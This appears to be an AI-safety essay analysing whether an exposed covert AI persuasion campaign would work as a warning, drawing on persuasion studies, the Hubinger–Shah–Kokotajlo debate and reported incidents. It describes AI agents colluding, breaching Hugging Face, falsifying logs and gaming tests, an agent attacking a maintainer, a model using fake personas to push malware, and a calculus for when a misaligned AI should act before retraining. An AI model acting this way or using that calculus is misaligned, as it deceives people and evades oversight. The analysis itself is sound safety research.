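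In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap would add 20 months to the two years even if task lengths kept doubling every four months, and Naam thinks progress on real work is slower than the trend.

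A covert campaign also needs far more than 50 per cent reliability. METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, particularly when mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. An AI that avoided serious slips on 98 per cent of days would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of avoiding them for all 270 days of the campaign. Many slips would go unnoticed, as they did in the Burke Institute's articles, but each would leave another trace.

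### How well AI persuades

In a single conversation, AI now persuades people better than skilled humans do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policies by text with an AI or a human. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a non-political chat. The AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on both what people did and what they thought.

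The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI posing as a resident would have to keep to the same limits, because a 300-word reply within a second would look odd coming from a retired electrician. It would still argue as well as a coached elite debater, and one AI could hold thousands of such conversations at once.

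A chatbot that is openly an AI can write at full speed, but it has to wait for its subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 American voters first spent four weeks getting used to a purpose-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. This shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote. Another group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

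The hidden arguments had few chances to work. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Longer or heavier exposure didn't seem to make the arguments more persuasive. The effect did not clearly grow from week to week. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views didn't shift any more.

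Effects may also fade. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot portray social media positively, and about 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later. If influence kept fading at that rate, a steady campaign would level off at about twice what it gained in a month. It would then have to keep operating, and so keep leaving traces, just to hold that level. Some other studies have found more durable changes, so this is a pessimistic case for the campaigner.

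Users noticed even the hidden persuasion, rating that version 0.13 standard deviations higher than the ordinary chatbot for "trying to persuade" them, and they were less willing to keep using it. They rated the openly persuasive version 1.55 standard deviations higher. Dividing each version's change in opinion by its rise in suspicion gives 0.27 for the hidden version and 0.23 for the open one. The comparison is rough because the hidden version's effect was barely distinguishable from zero, but it gives little sign that hiding the persuasion made it less noticeable for the same amount of influence.

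Suspicion among users falls far short of exposure, however. Users of the persuasive version trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages. Velez and colleagues think independent auditors could do better by asking a chatbot the same questions over time and checking whether its answers have become more political.

This experiment probably understates what a determined AI could do. It used written instructions instead of special training, and the participants knew they were in a study. We can also infer little from it about an AI that has posed as someone's friend for nine months and can choose whom to talk to and when to bring up the bill.

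### Which side autonomy helps

A more autonomous AI can widen a campaign more easily than it can shorten one. It can run more personas without hiring anyone, but people still take time to trust a stranger, and parliaments still follow their own timetables. Jia Tan spent almost 28 months winning Lasse Collin's confidence. If an operator ran ten times as many personas over the same nine months, at the same risk per message, the detection rate would rise from 0.05 to 0.5 a month and the chance of exposure from 36 to 99 per cent. The operator could avoid that increase by keeping the campaign small and using the extra ability to choose better targets.

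Defenders can also use autonomous AI to read transcripts and compare accounts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Parts of the defenders' work resemble those tasks, since an investigator can often check whether two accounts share a server, while a campaigner may wait months to learn whether a friendship has changed a vote.

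AI systems may become excellent at persuading people in conversation while they are still poor at strategy. Researchers can measure the effect of a fourteen-minute conversation with a survey, so developers can train models to do better at it. They have no comparable score for the judgement that a long campaign needs. A system with such uneven skills would be more likely to attempt a campaign and mishandle it.

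### The debate over whether a weaker system would try

A campaign can serve as a warning only if a system starts it before it is good enough to win. In an online exchange that began in 2020, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger doubted that this would happen. If developers train a deceptive model and miss the deception, he argued, they will deploy many copies of it and may build its successors from it. Systems with the same goals could all wait for the best moment and then turn on people together, leaving no chance of recovery. He expected developers to catch a model that was worse at deception during training and not release it. He didn't count that as a warning shot, because the model would have done no harm in the real world.

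Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought this required a sudden jump in ability, from AIs that can barely deceive anyone to AIs that can carry out a coordinated takeover. If abilities grow gradually, AIs should go through a period when they deceive people and get caught. Humans deceive each other over smaller things without waiting until they can take over the world, and Shah saw no reason to expect AIs to behave differently.

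Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Hubinger could be right even if an AI's skills at taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether it was strong enough to take over all improved smoothly, without any jump. If the AI became good at deception and at judging its own strength before it could take over, it would hold back until it could win, and its first attempt would succeed. He compared this to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew are on their side.

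Shah put the chance of seeing a failed takeover before a successful one at only 20 per cent. He thought lesser failures were much more likely, giving 90 per cent to something like an AI embezzling money or running a Ponzi scheme, and 60 per cent to an AI deliberately doing enough damage to be huge news. These rough guesses assumed that progress would be gradual and that the underlying problem would still be unsolved when AIs became able to do such things.

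By the end, much of the disagreement was about how much effect lesser failures would have. Kokotajlo expected them to make institutions only moderately more careful, while Shah thought that laboratory evidence could be enough if it created an expert consensus.

Influence campaigns fall between embezzlement and takeover. Kokotajlo argued that small deceptions are seldom worthwhile for an AI, because a company that discovers its AI has tricked it out of money will try to get the money back and shut the AI down. He allowed an exception for an AI that spent the money on lobbying for legal rights so that nobody could shut it down. The campaign against the inspection bill has a similar aim. Success would make the system harder to find or stop, so the campaign might be worth trying well before a takeover was possible.

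### Reasons for a rash attempt

Even if most systems would wait, one reckless system could expose the others. This is the "Leeroy Jenkins" argument, named after a player in a *World of Warcraft* video who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning the attack.

A simple model shows why the boldest system matters more than the typical one. In it, a thousand AIs secretly want power, and each needs ten years of preparation. Each AI estimates the time required, and the estimates are centred on ten years with a standard deviation of two. Most estimates are close to the truth, but the first AI to act is the one with the lowest estimate, which would be about 3.5 years on average. With ten AIs, the first would act after about 6.9 years, and with three, after about 8.3.

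The result depends on the errors being independent. If three-quarters of the variance came from a mistake that all thousand AIs shared, the first would act after about 6.8 years. If they were identical copies that always made the same mistake, the first attempt would come after ten years on average and would be as likely to come late as early. This illustrates Hubinger's point about systems with a common origin. Real systems come from several companies, which train them on different data and for different purposes, but many learn from the same text and from each other's outputs.

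Rapid progress can also defeat the argument. An overconfident early system may still plan for several years, and in that time developers may release a better one that needs only months. The better system could then succeed before the early one has begun.

The risk of being retrained gives even a well-informed system a reason to act when it will probably fail. Suppose a system estimates that a campaign has a 10 per cent chance of success now, and that a stronger version of itself would have a 90 per cent chance in a year. If failing now would lose it the later chance but have no other consequence for it, the system should wait only if its goals have more than an 11 per cent chance of surviving the year. If retraining had a 20 per cent chance of changing its goals each month, they would have about a 7 per cent chance of surviving, and the system would do better to act now. At 10 per cent a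 month, they would have about a 28 per cent chance, and it should wait.

Current models sometimes exceed their permissions. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would do this when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Exceeding a target to finish a task suggests that a model may act without much regard for the consequences of being caught, although it is not an attempt to gain power. The newer model's result is harder to interpret, since a model that respected its limits and one that had learned when to be careful could both score zero.

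### Reasons to wait or choose another route

A system that knew its estimate might be wrong could allow a margin for error. In the model with a thousand AIs, the first attempt would come after about 10.5 years on average if each AI added seven years to its own estimate. One AI that added no margin would be enough to undo this delay, but developers try to correct models that break rules in tests, which could remove the incautious ones first and leave few of them in service.

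Replacement is also less of a threat to a system that expects its successor to share its goals. Hubinger gave several reasons why a successor might. Developers may copy a model or adjust it only slightly, they may repeat the same training process, and a misaligned model that helps build the next one could pass its goals on. Shah wasn't convinced that misaligned goals would be so uniform. If he is right, each new release puts the previous system's plans at risk, and some systems would have reason to hurry.

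A cautious system that avoids a public campaign could still give slightly slanted advice to a few officials, or be so useful that people hand it influence. Either route would leave much less evidence than running forty personas. Findings from Velez and colleagues suggest that slanted answers would change few minds among the general public, but a system advising a minister needs to persuade only one person, who has already raised the subject.

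Even a premature campaign might fail without anyone recognising it as a campaign, as when Reddit's filters removed most of the Zurich experiment's accounts. The AI could then learn from the attempt and try again.

### When failures would be visible

Combining persuasion with autonomy makes a visible failure more likely if the system needs many people's support and someone can access the records and searches them. A visible failure is also more likely if many systems try independently, and if some of them overrate their abilities or expect to lose their goals soon. Under these conditions, a more autonomous system leaves more traces without becoming much more discreet.

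Otherwise, detection may mainly remove the careless systems. Suppose a hundred systems each run a one-year campaign. Thirty are careless, with a detection rate of 0.2 a month, and seventy are careful, with a rate of 0.005. Investigators would expose about 27 careless systems and 4 careful ones. About 66 of the 69 undetected systems would be careful.

The world would still get an early warning in this example. If all the campaigns started together, the first would be exposed within about a week on average, and people who understood it could look for the others. But if caution or a common origin meant that only one system ever tried, and that system was careful, the chance of exposing it within the year would be about 6 per cent.

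Developers could also respond to early failures in ways that make them less useful as warnings. If they train each exposed model until it stops doing what gave it away, they may remove its tendency to run such campaigns, or they may only make it more careful. Later systems would produce fewer visible failures in either case, so observers could not tell from the decline which had happened.

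## Judging whether an exposed campaign would count as a warning

Suppose investigators find the forty invented residents in the seventh month. They show that one operator ran all the accounts, and the platform removes them. Newspapers would probably blame a lobbying firm or a foreign government, because people were behind the AI-assisted campaigns caught so far. For the discovery to count as a warning about AI, investigators would also have to show that the operator was an AI, that no person had told it to run the accounts, and that it was pursuing aims its developers never intended.

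### What investigators have to establish

Platform records can often show whether accounts work together, but they provide less evidence about who or what is running them. An account that posts day and night for weeks is probably automated, but many people automate their accounts.

Investigators need the AI's instructions to find out whether a person ordered the campaign. The operator has these, and the model's developer may have them too. To learn the AI's aims, investigators also need a record of its reasoning, which they are unlikely to get if the AI ran on a rented machine.

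An AI acting for itself is also very unlikely from the start, since governments and companies already use agents to run fake accounts. Suppose that 99 of every 100 campaigns run by agents have a person behind them, and that investigators identify that person in 60 per cent of those cases. They would then find nobody behind about 40 of the 99 human-ordered campaigns, and nobody behind the one that an AI started. Failing to find an operator would raise the chance that the AI acted for itself from 1 per cent to only about 2.5 per cent. To get from 1 per cent to even odds, investigators would need evidence that is 99 times as likely if the AI acted for itself as if a person ordered the campaign. A complete set of the developer's logs that contained no instruction to start a campaign might be strong enough.

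### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human who understands each change. The agent looked into his past work and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In his first account, which the AI Incident Database preserves as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh called this an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper".

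The attack was a single post, and it didn't get the agent's code accepted. The agent was open about being an AI, so the main uncertainty was whether a person had written or ordered the attack. Shambaugh examined the agent's public activity in a follow-up post on his blog, The Shamblog. It had worked for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own at the time, but its owner could still have told it to retaliate.

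The owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, the owner had set the agent up as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent ran on the owner's own set-up and switched between models from several providers, so no AI company had the full view of its activity that led to the discovery of most known AI-assisted campaigns.

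The owner also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none to harm anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the owner did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that its owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. In the 75 per cent case, either the owner carelessly wrote a combative personality or the agent became combative by editing its own file. Only the agent's own edits would come close to an AI acquiring aims that nobody gave it. If the two were equally likely, the probability of that explanation would be about 38 per cent. This much uncertainty remained even though the agent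 admitted to being an AI, left a public record and had an owner who explained the set-up.

Nobody can verify the owner's story. Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed to own the agent to prove it by posting a code from one of its accounts. An AI that controlled its own accounts could pass that test, so an AI running a covert campaign might be able to invent an owner and confess in that person's name.

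The AI's degree of autonomy matters a good deal for early warning. If the owner ordered the attack, it is a case of misuse and gives little reason to expect AIs to start campaigns of their own. Shambaugh thinks the exact degree matters little to most people, because cheap and untraceable harassment does the same damage either way.

### Sixty-nine days of traces at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many agents worked together and left traces for weeks, so the case is a rare record of what people do when they see such traces, although the agents were not trying to persuade the public of anything.

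The dates in the table come mainly from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). *The Hugging Face Incident* (huggingface.wtf) quotes OpenAI's technical report for the first message.

| Date (2026) | Trace | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
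| Late May | Staff see agents using a shared message board and going online without permission | They let the work continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage | OpenAI deletes the messages and starts repairs |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | No known response |
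| 11–12 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI gets in touch, unaware that its own agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI finds that agents have also compromised its own systems | It starts to investigate and cancels stolen credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learns that it already has, because of the attack | OpenAI makes the connection |

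OpenAI made the connection 69 days after the first message and about eight weeks after its staff first noticed something odd. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

People saw several of these traces in time but did not realise what they meant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, stresses that the staff who saw the message board in May did not tell their superiors. The team that handled the July outage did not know about the board, so it wiped the messages without understanding their importance. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

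Some employees had been worried even earlier. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two of them told executives the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time.

OpenAI let outside investigators read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. If each message had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the group, exposure would have been almost certain. The group was actually exposed when Hugging Face noticed the damage and OpenAI traced it to its own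 agents through the stolen credentials. As with the XZ Utils backdoor, people had a technical problem to investigate, and a persuasion campaign might never cause one.

None of the agents is known to have warned a human, although huggingface.wtf quotes three that considered it. This is only weak evidence that AI conspirators keep secrets better than people do, because even at the highest of Grimes's leak rates, a group of 1,200 human conspirators would have had only about a 0.4 per cent chance of being exposed by a member within five days.

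The case also provides little evidence about AI agents' patience. The 69 days covered agents from several training runs and tests rather than one continuous plan, and the joint effort that led to the attack lasted less than a week. The agents were trying to pass a test, which in many cases was impossible to pass honestly. METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI likewise describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to complete the evaluation.

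It is better evidence that agents can organise themselves. The agents in this case divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators checked. Someone investigating an AI's campaign could not assume its logs were accurate.

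collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that a separate group of agents left on a small, public German wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and were sharing answers to their tasks. The researchers who found the posts believe OpenAI had already discovered them and told no one. The public learned of them on 4 September.

### A warning that people read differently

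OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August. The company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, according to Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (2026). It promised closer monitoring, including of its models' reasoning, and a central team to respond to incidents. By the end of September it had paused training of its most advanced models and delayed a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). It shelved that model's planned October release after alignment tests, and has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

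Other companies searched their own records or answered journalists' questions, and Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Google disclosed its cases, which dated from May, only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. One exposure can therefore lead to others, as investigators of human campaigns have also found.

This is a fairly strong response to an incident that did limited damage, and it counts against the view that people will dismiss any AI failure short of a catastrophe. But OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what they had been warned about. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, rejected the word "rogue" because the agents had cheated to do what they were asked to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted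 the word as a description of behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not as a sign that the models had malicious goals. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, blamed the people who designed the experiment and kept it running. Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of treating a deeper problem as a mostly ordinary one.

These readings lead to different remedies. A company that accepts Thomas's view will improve its test environments and supervise them more closely, while one that shares Mowshowitz's view would have to ask whether its training produces models it can't trust even in a well-built environment.

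Governments moved more slowly. On 22 July, Fortune (2026) asked whether the incident would finally lead to AI safety regulation. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August, but *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Europe's incident-reporting rules might not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

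People would find it even easier to dispute whether an influence campaign counted as a warning. Hugging Face could point to a crime and a list of stolen credentials, and OpenAI could not plausibly deny that its agents were involved. The two hundred people who befriended the invented residents would have lost nothing they could report to the police, and some would still believe the inspection bill was a bad idea.

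### Gwern's objection

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that nobody should count on such events to settle the matter, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing very bad happens in one, so a sceptic can always describe it as a minor bug that engineers have since fixed. Promising to worry after a warning shot is therefore circular, since people will only call an event a warning shot if it convinces them.

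Like Carlsmith, Gwern expects early attempts by weak systems to look amateurish. He compares them to a small child threatening to kill someone. Adults find this funny because they expect the child to grow out of it, but they don't have the same reason to expect that of an AI. His main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Microsoft patched it, people made songs and jokes about it, and later reports of similar behaviour no longer seemed new.

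Accident investigators call it the normalisation of deviance when people see a fault, nothing terrible follows, and they come to accept it as normal. After a disaster, investigators find a long list of earlier signs. OpenAI's records for May and June fit this description well, since staff saw agents break the rules and let the work go on.

The later response fits Gwern's view less well. Many people called the attack a warning within days, although it was survivable and nobody died. Gwern could reply that most of them were already worried. A better test would be whether sceptics changed their minds. OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that a company can change its plans, at least for a few months, even when it has a strong commercial reason to play down the danger.

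His objection is probably strongest for influence campaigns, because a weak system's first campaign would look like spam. The accounts might contradict their own life stories or praise the wrong bill, and the people who exposed them would have good reason not to take the campaign seriously.

### Agreeing on the signs beforehand

One way to reduce such arguments is to decide in advance what would count as a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying in theory, from indications, which are documented evidence that those behaviours have occurred. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, the pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in a model's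 behaviour. Manipulation includes influencing the AI's human operators.

The table shortens the institute's warning levels and adds an invented example for each.

| Level | Evidence | Example from persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed | No known attempts |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | A model plans a network of fake accounts in a laboratory exercise |
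| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree | One agent tries to shame one maintainer |
| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern | Agents from different companies put pressure on people who get in their way |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm | An AI secretly runs the forty residents for its own ends |
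| 5 | Controls have failed and corrections do not work | Copies of the AI go on campaigning after its developer tries to stop them |

A single covert campaign could reach Level 4 if meeting any one of the criteria is enough, because the campaign would combine scheming, manipulation and deception. But the levels apply to AI systems that escape their operators' control. If a lobbying firm had ordered the same campaign, it would be misuse and might not qualify for any level. Investigators would have to establish who, if anyone, ordered the campaign before assigning a level.

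The July incident shows that real events can be hard to assign to a level. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it harmed another company, which suggests Level 4. Even so, a government that had agreed to act at Level 4 would at least be arguing about a published criterion, and would find it harder to keep asking for more proof.

### Persuading the people who must respond

An AI that is good at persuasion might also influence the people who decide whether it has done anything wrong. A small example comes from July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The model took such action in 9 of 43 runs, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). In the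 worst case, it sent harmful code to a software project unrelated to the test, then invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic called this "a serious failure of alignment".

The maintainer, Demir, had spotted the problem and said so. One account argued with him, and a second claimed to have reviewed the code independently and found it useful. Demir did not know that both were AI, and he began to doubt his own conclusions, SC Media reported. He then tested the code in isolation and used Claude to help evaluate it.

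The tactic resembles the one that "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" used on the maintainer of XZ Utils, except that here an AI used it without being asked. That makes this the closest known case to an AI-run influence campaign, though it had only one target and was part of a hacking test. Demir could run the code and see what it did, but most officials would have no similar way to check. A committee clerk who hears that the friendly electrician is an AI would have to decide which people to believe, some of whom may be the electrician's friends.

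A campaign could make officials less likely to treat it as a warning by winning over just a few of them. Suppose nine officials vote on whether to treat the forty residents as a warning about AI. If each has an independent 60 per cent chance of voting yes, the probability of a majority voting yes is about 73 per cent. If the campaign has befriended two of them so well that they will always vote no, five of the other seven must vote yes, and the probability falls to about 42 per cent.

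Investigators can be influenced too. METR's team had so many long transcripts that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. If those agents shared a misaligned model's aims, they could leave out the most revealing passages. The team also acknowledged that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outsiders had affected some of its editing and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions.

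### From an attempt to a response

The steps from a first attempt to a useful warning can be put together in a rough calculation. Suppose that a power-seeking system has a 50 per cent chance of starting a campaign before it is strong enough to win. If it does, there is a 70 per cent chance that someone exposes the campaign in time, the figure from the earlier model of a 24-month campaign. Suppose also that people recognise an exposed campaign as an AI's own work 40 per cent of the time, and that they act on half of the cases they recognise. The chance that one system provides a warning that people heed is then

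0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.07

or 7 per cent. All four numbers are illustrative, but the calculation shows how much better detection could achieve by itself. If investigators exposed every campaign in time, the result would rise only to 10 per cent. If people recognised every exposed campaign for what it was, it would rise to 17.5 per cent.

More systems mean more chances of a warning. With ten independent systems, the chance of at least one that people heed is

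1 − (1 − 0.07)^10 = 52 per cent

This is almost certainly too high, because many of the same causes would decide the outcome for all ten systems. They would face the same governments, newspapers and AI companies. If those institutions can't tell an AI's campaign from a foreign government's, they will probably make the same mistake in all ten cases. Systems trained in similar ways may also make the same choice about whether to wait, and a method that hides one campaign may hide the others.

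The table treats each shared cause as all or nothing. In the second row, for example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the world would recognise and act on every exposed campaign, and an 80 per cent chance that it would respond to none.

| What the ten systems have in common | Chance of at least one heeded warning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% |
| Whether people recognise and act on an exposed campaign | 20% |
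| That, and whether the systems try early | 10% |
| Everything, including whether investigators expose them | 7% |

In the second row, there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the ten campaigns is exposed, but four times out of five nobody responds. Real cases would fall between the rows. People might learn from a campaign they had misread and recognise the next one, which would raise the chance of a response. They might also get used to such campaigns, as Gwern fears, and pay less attention to each new one.
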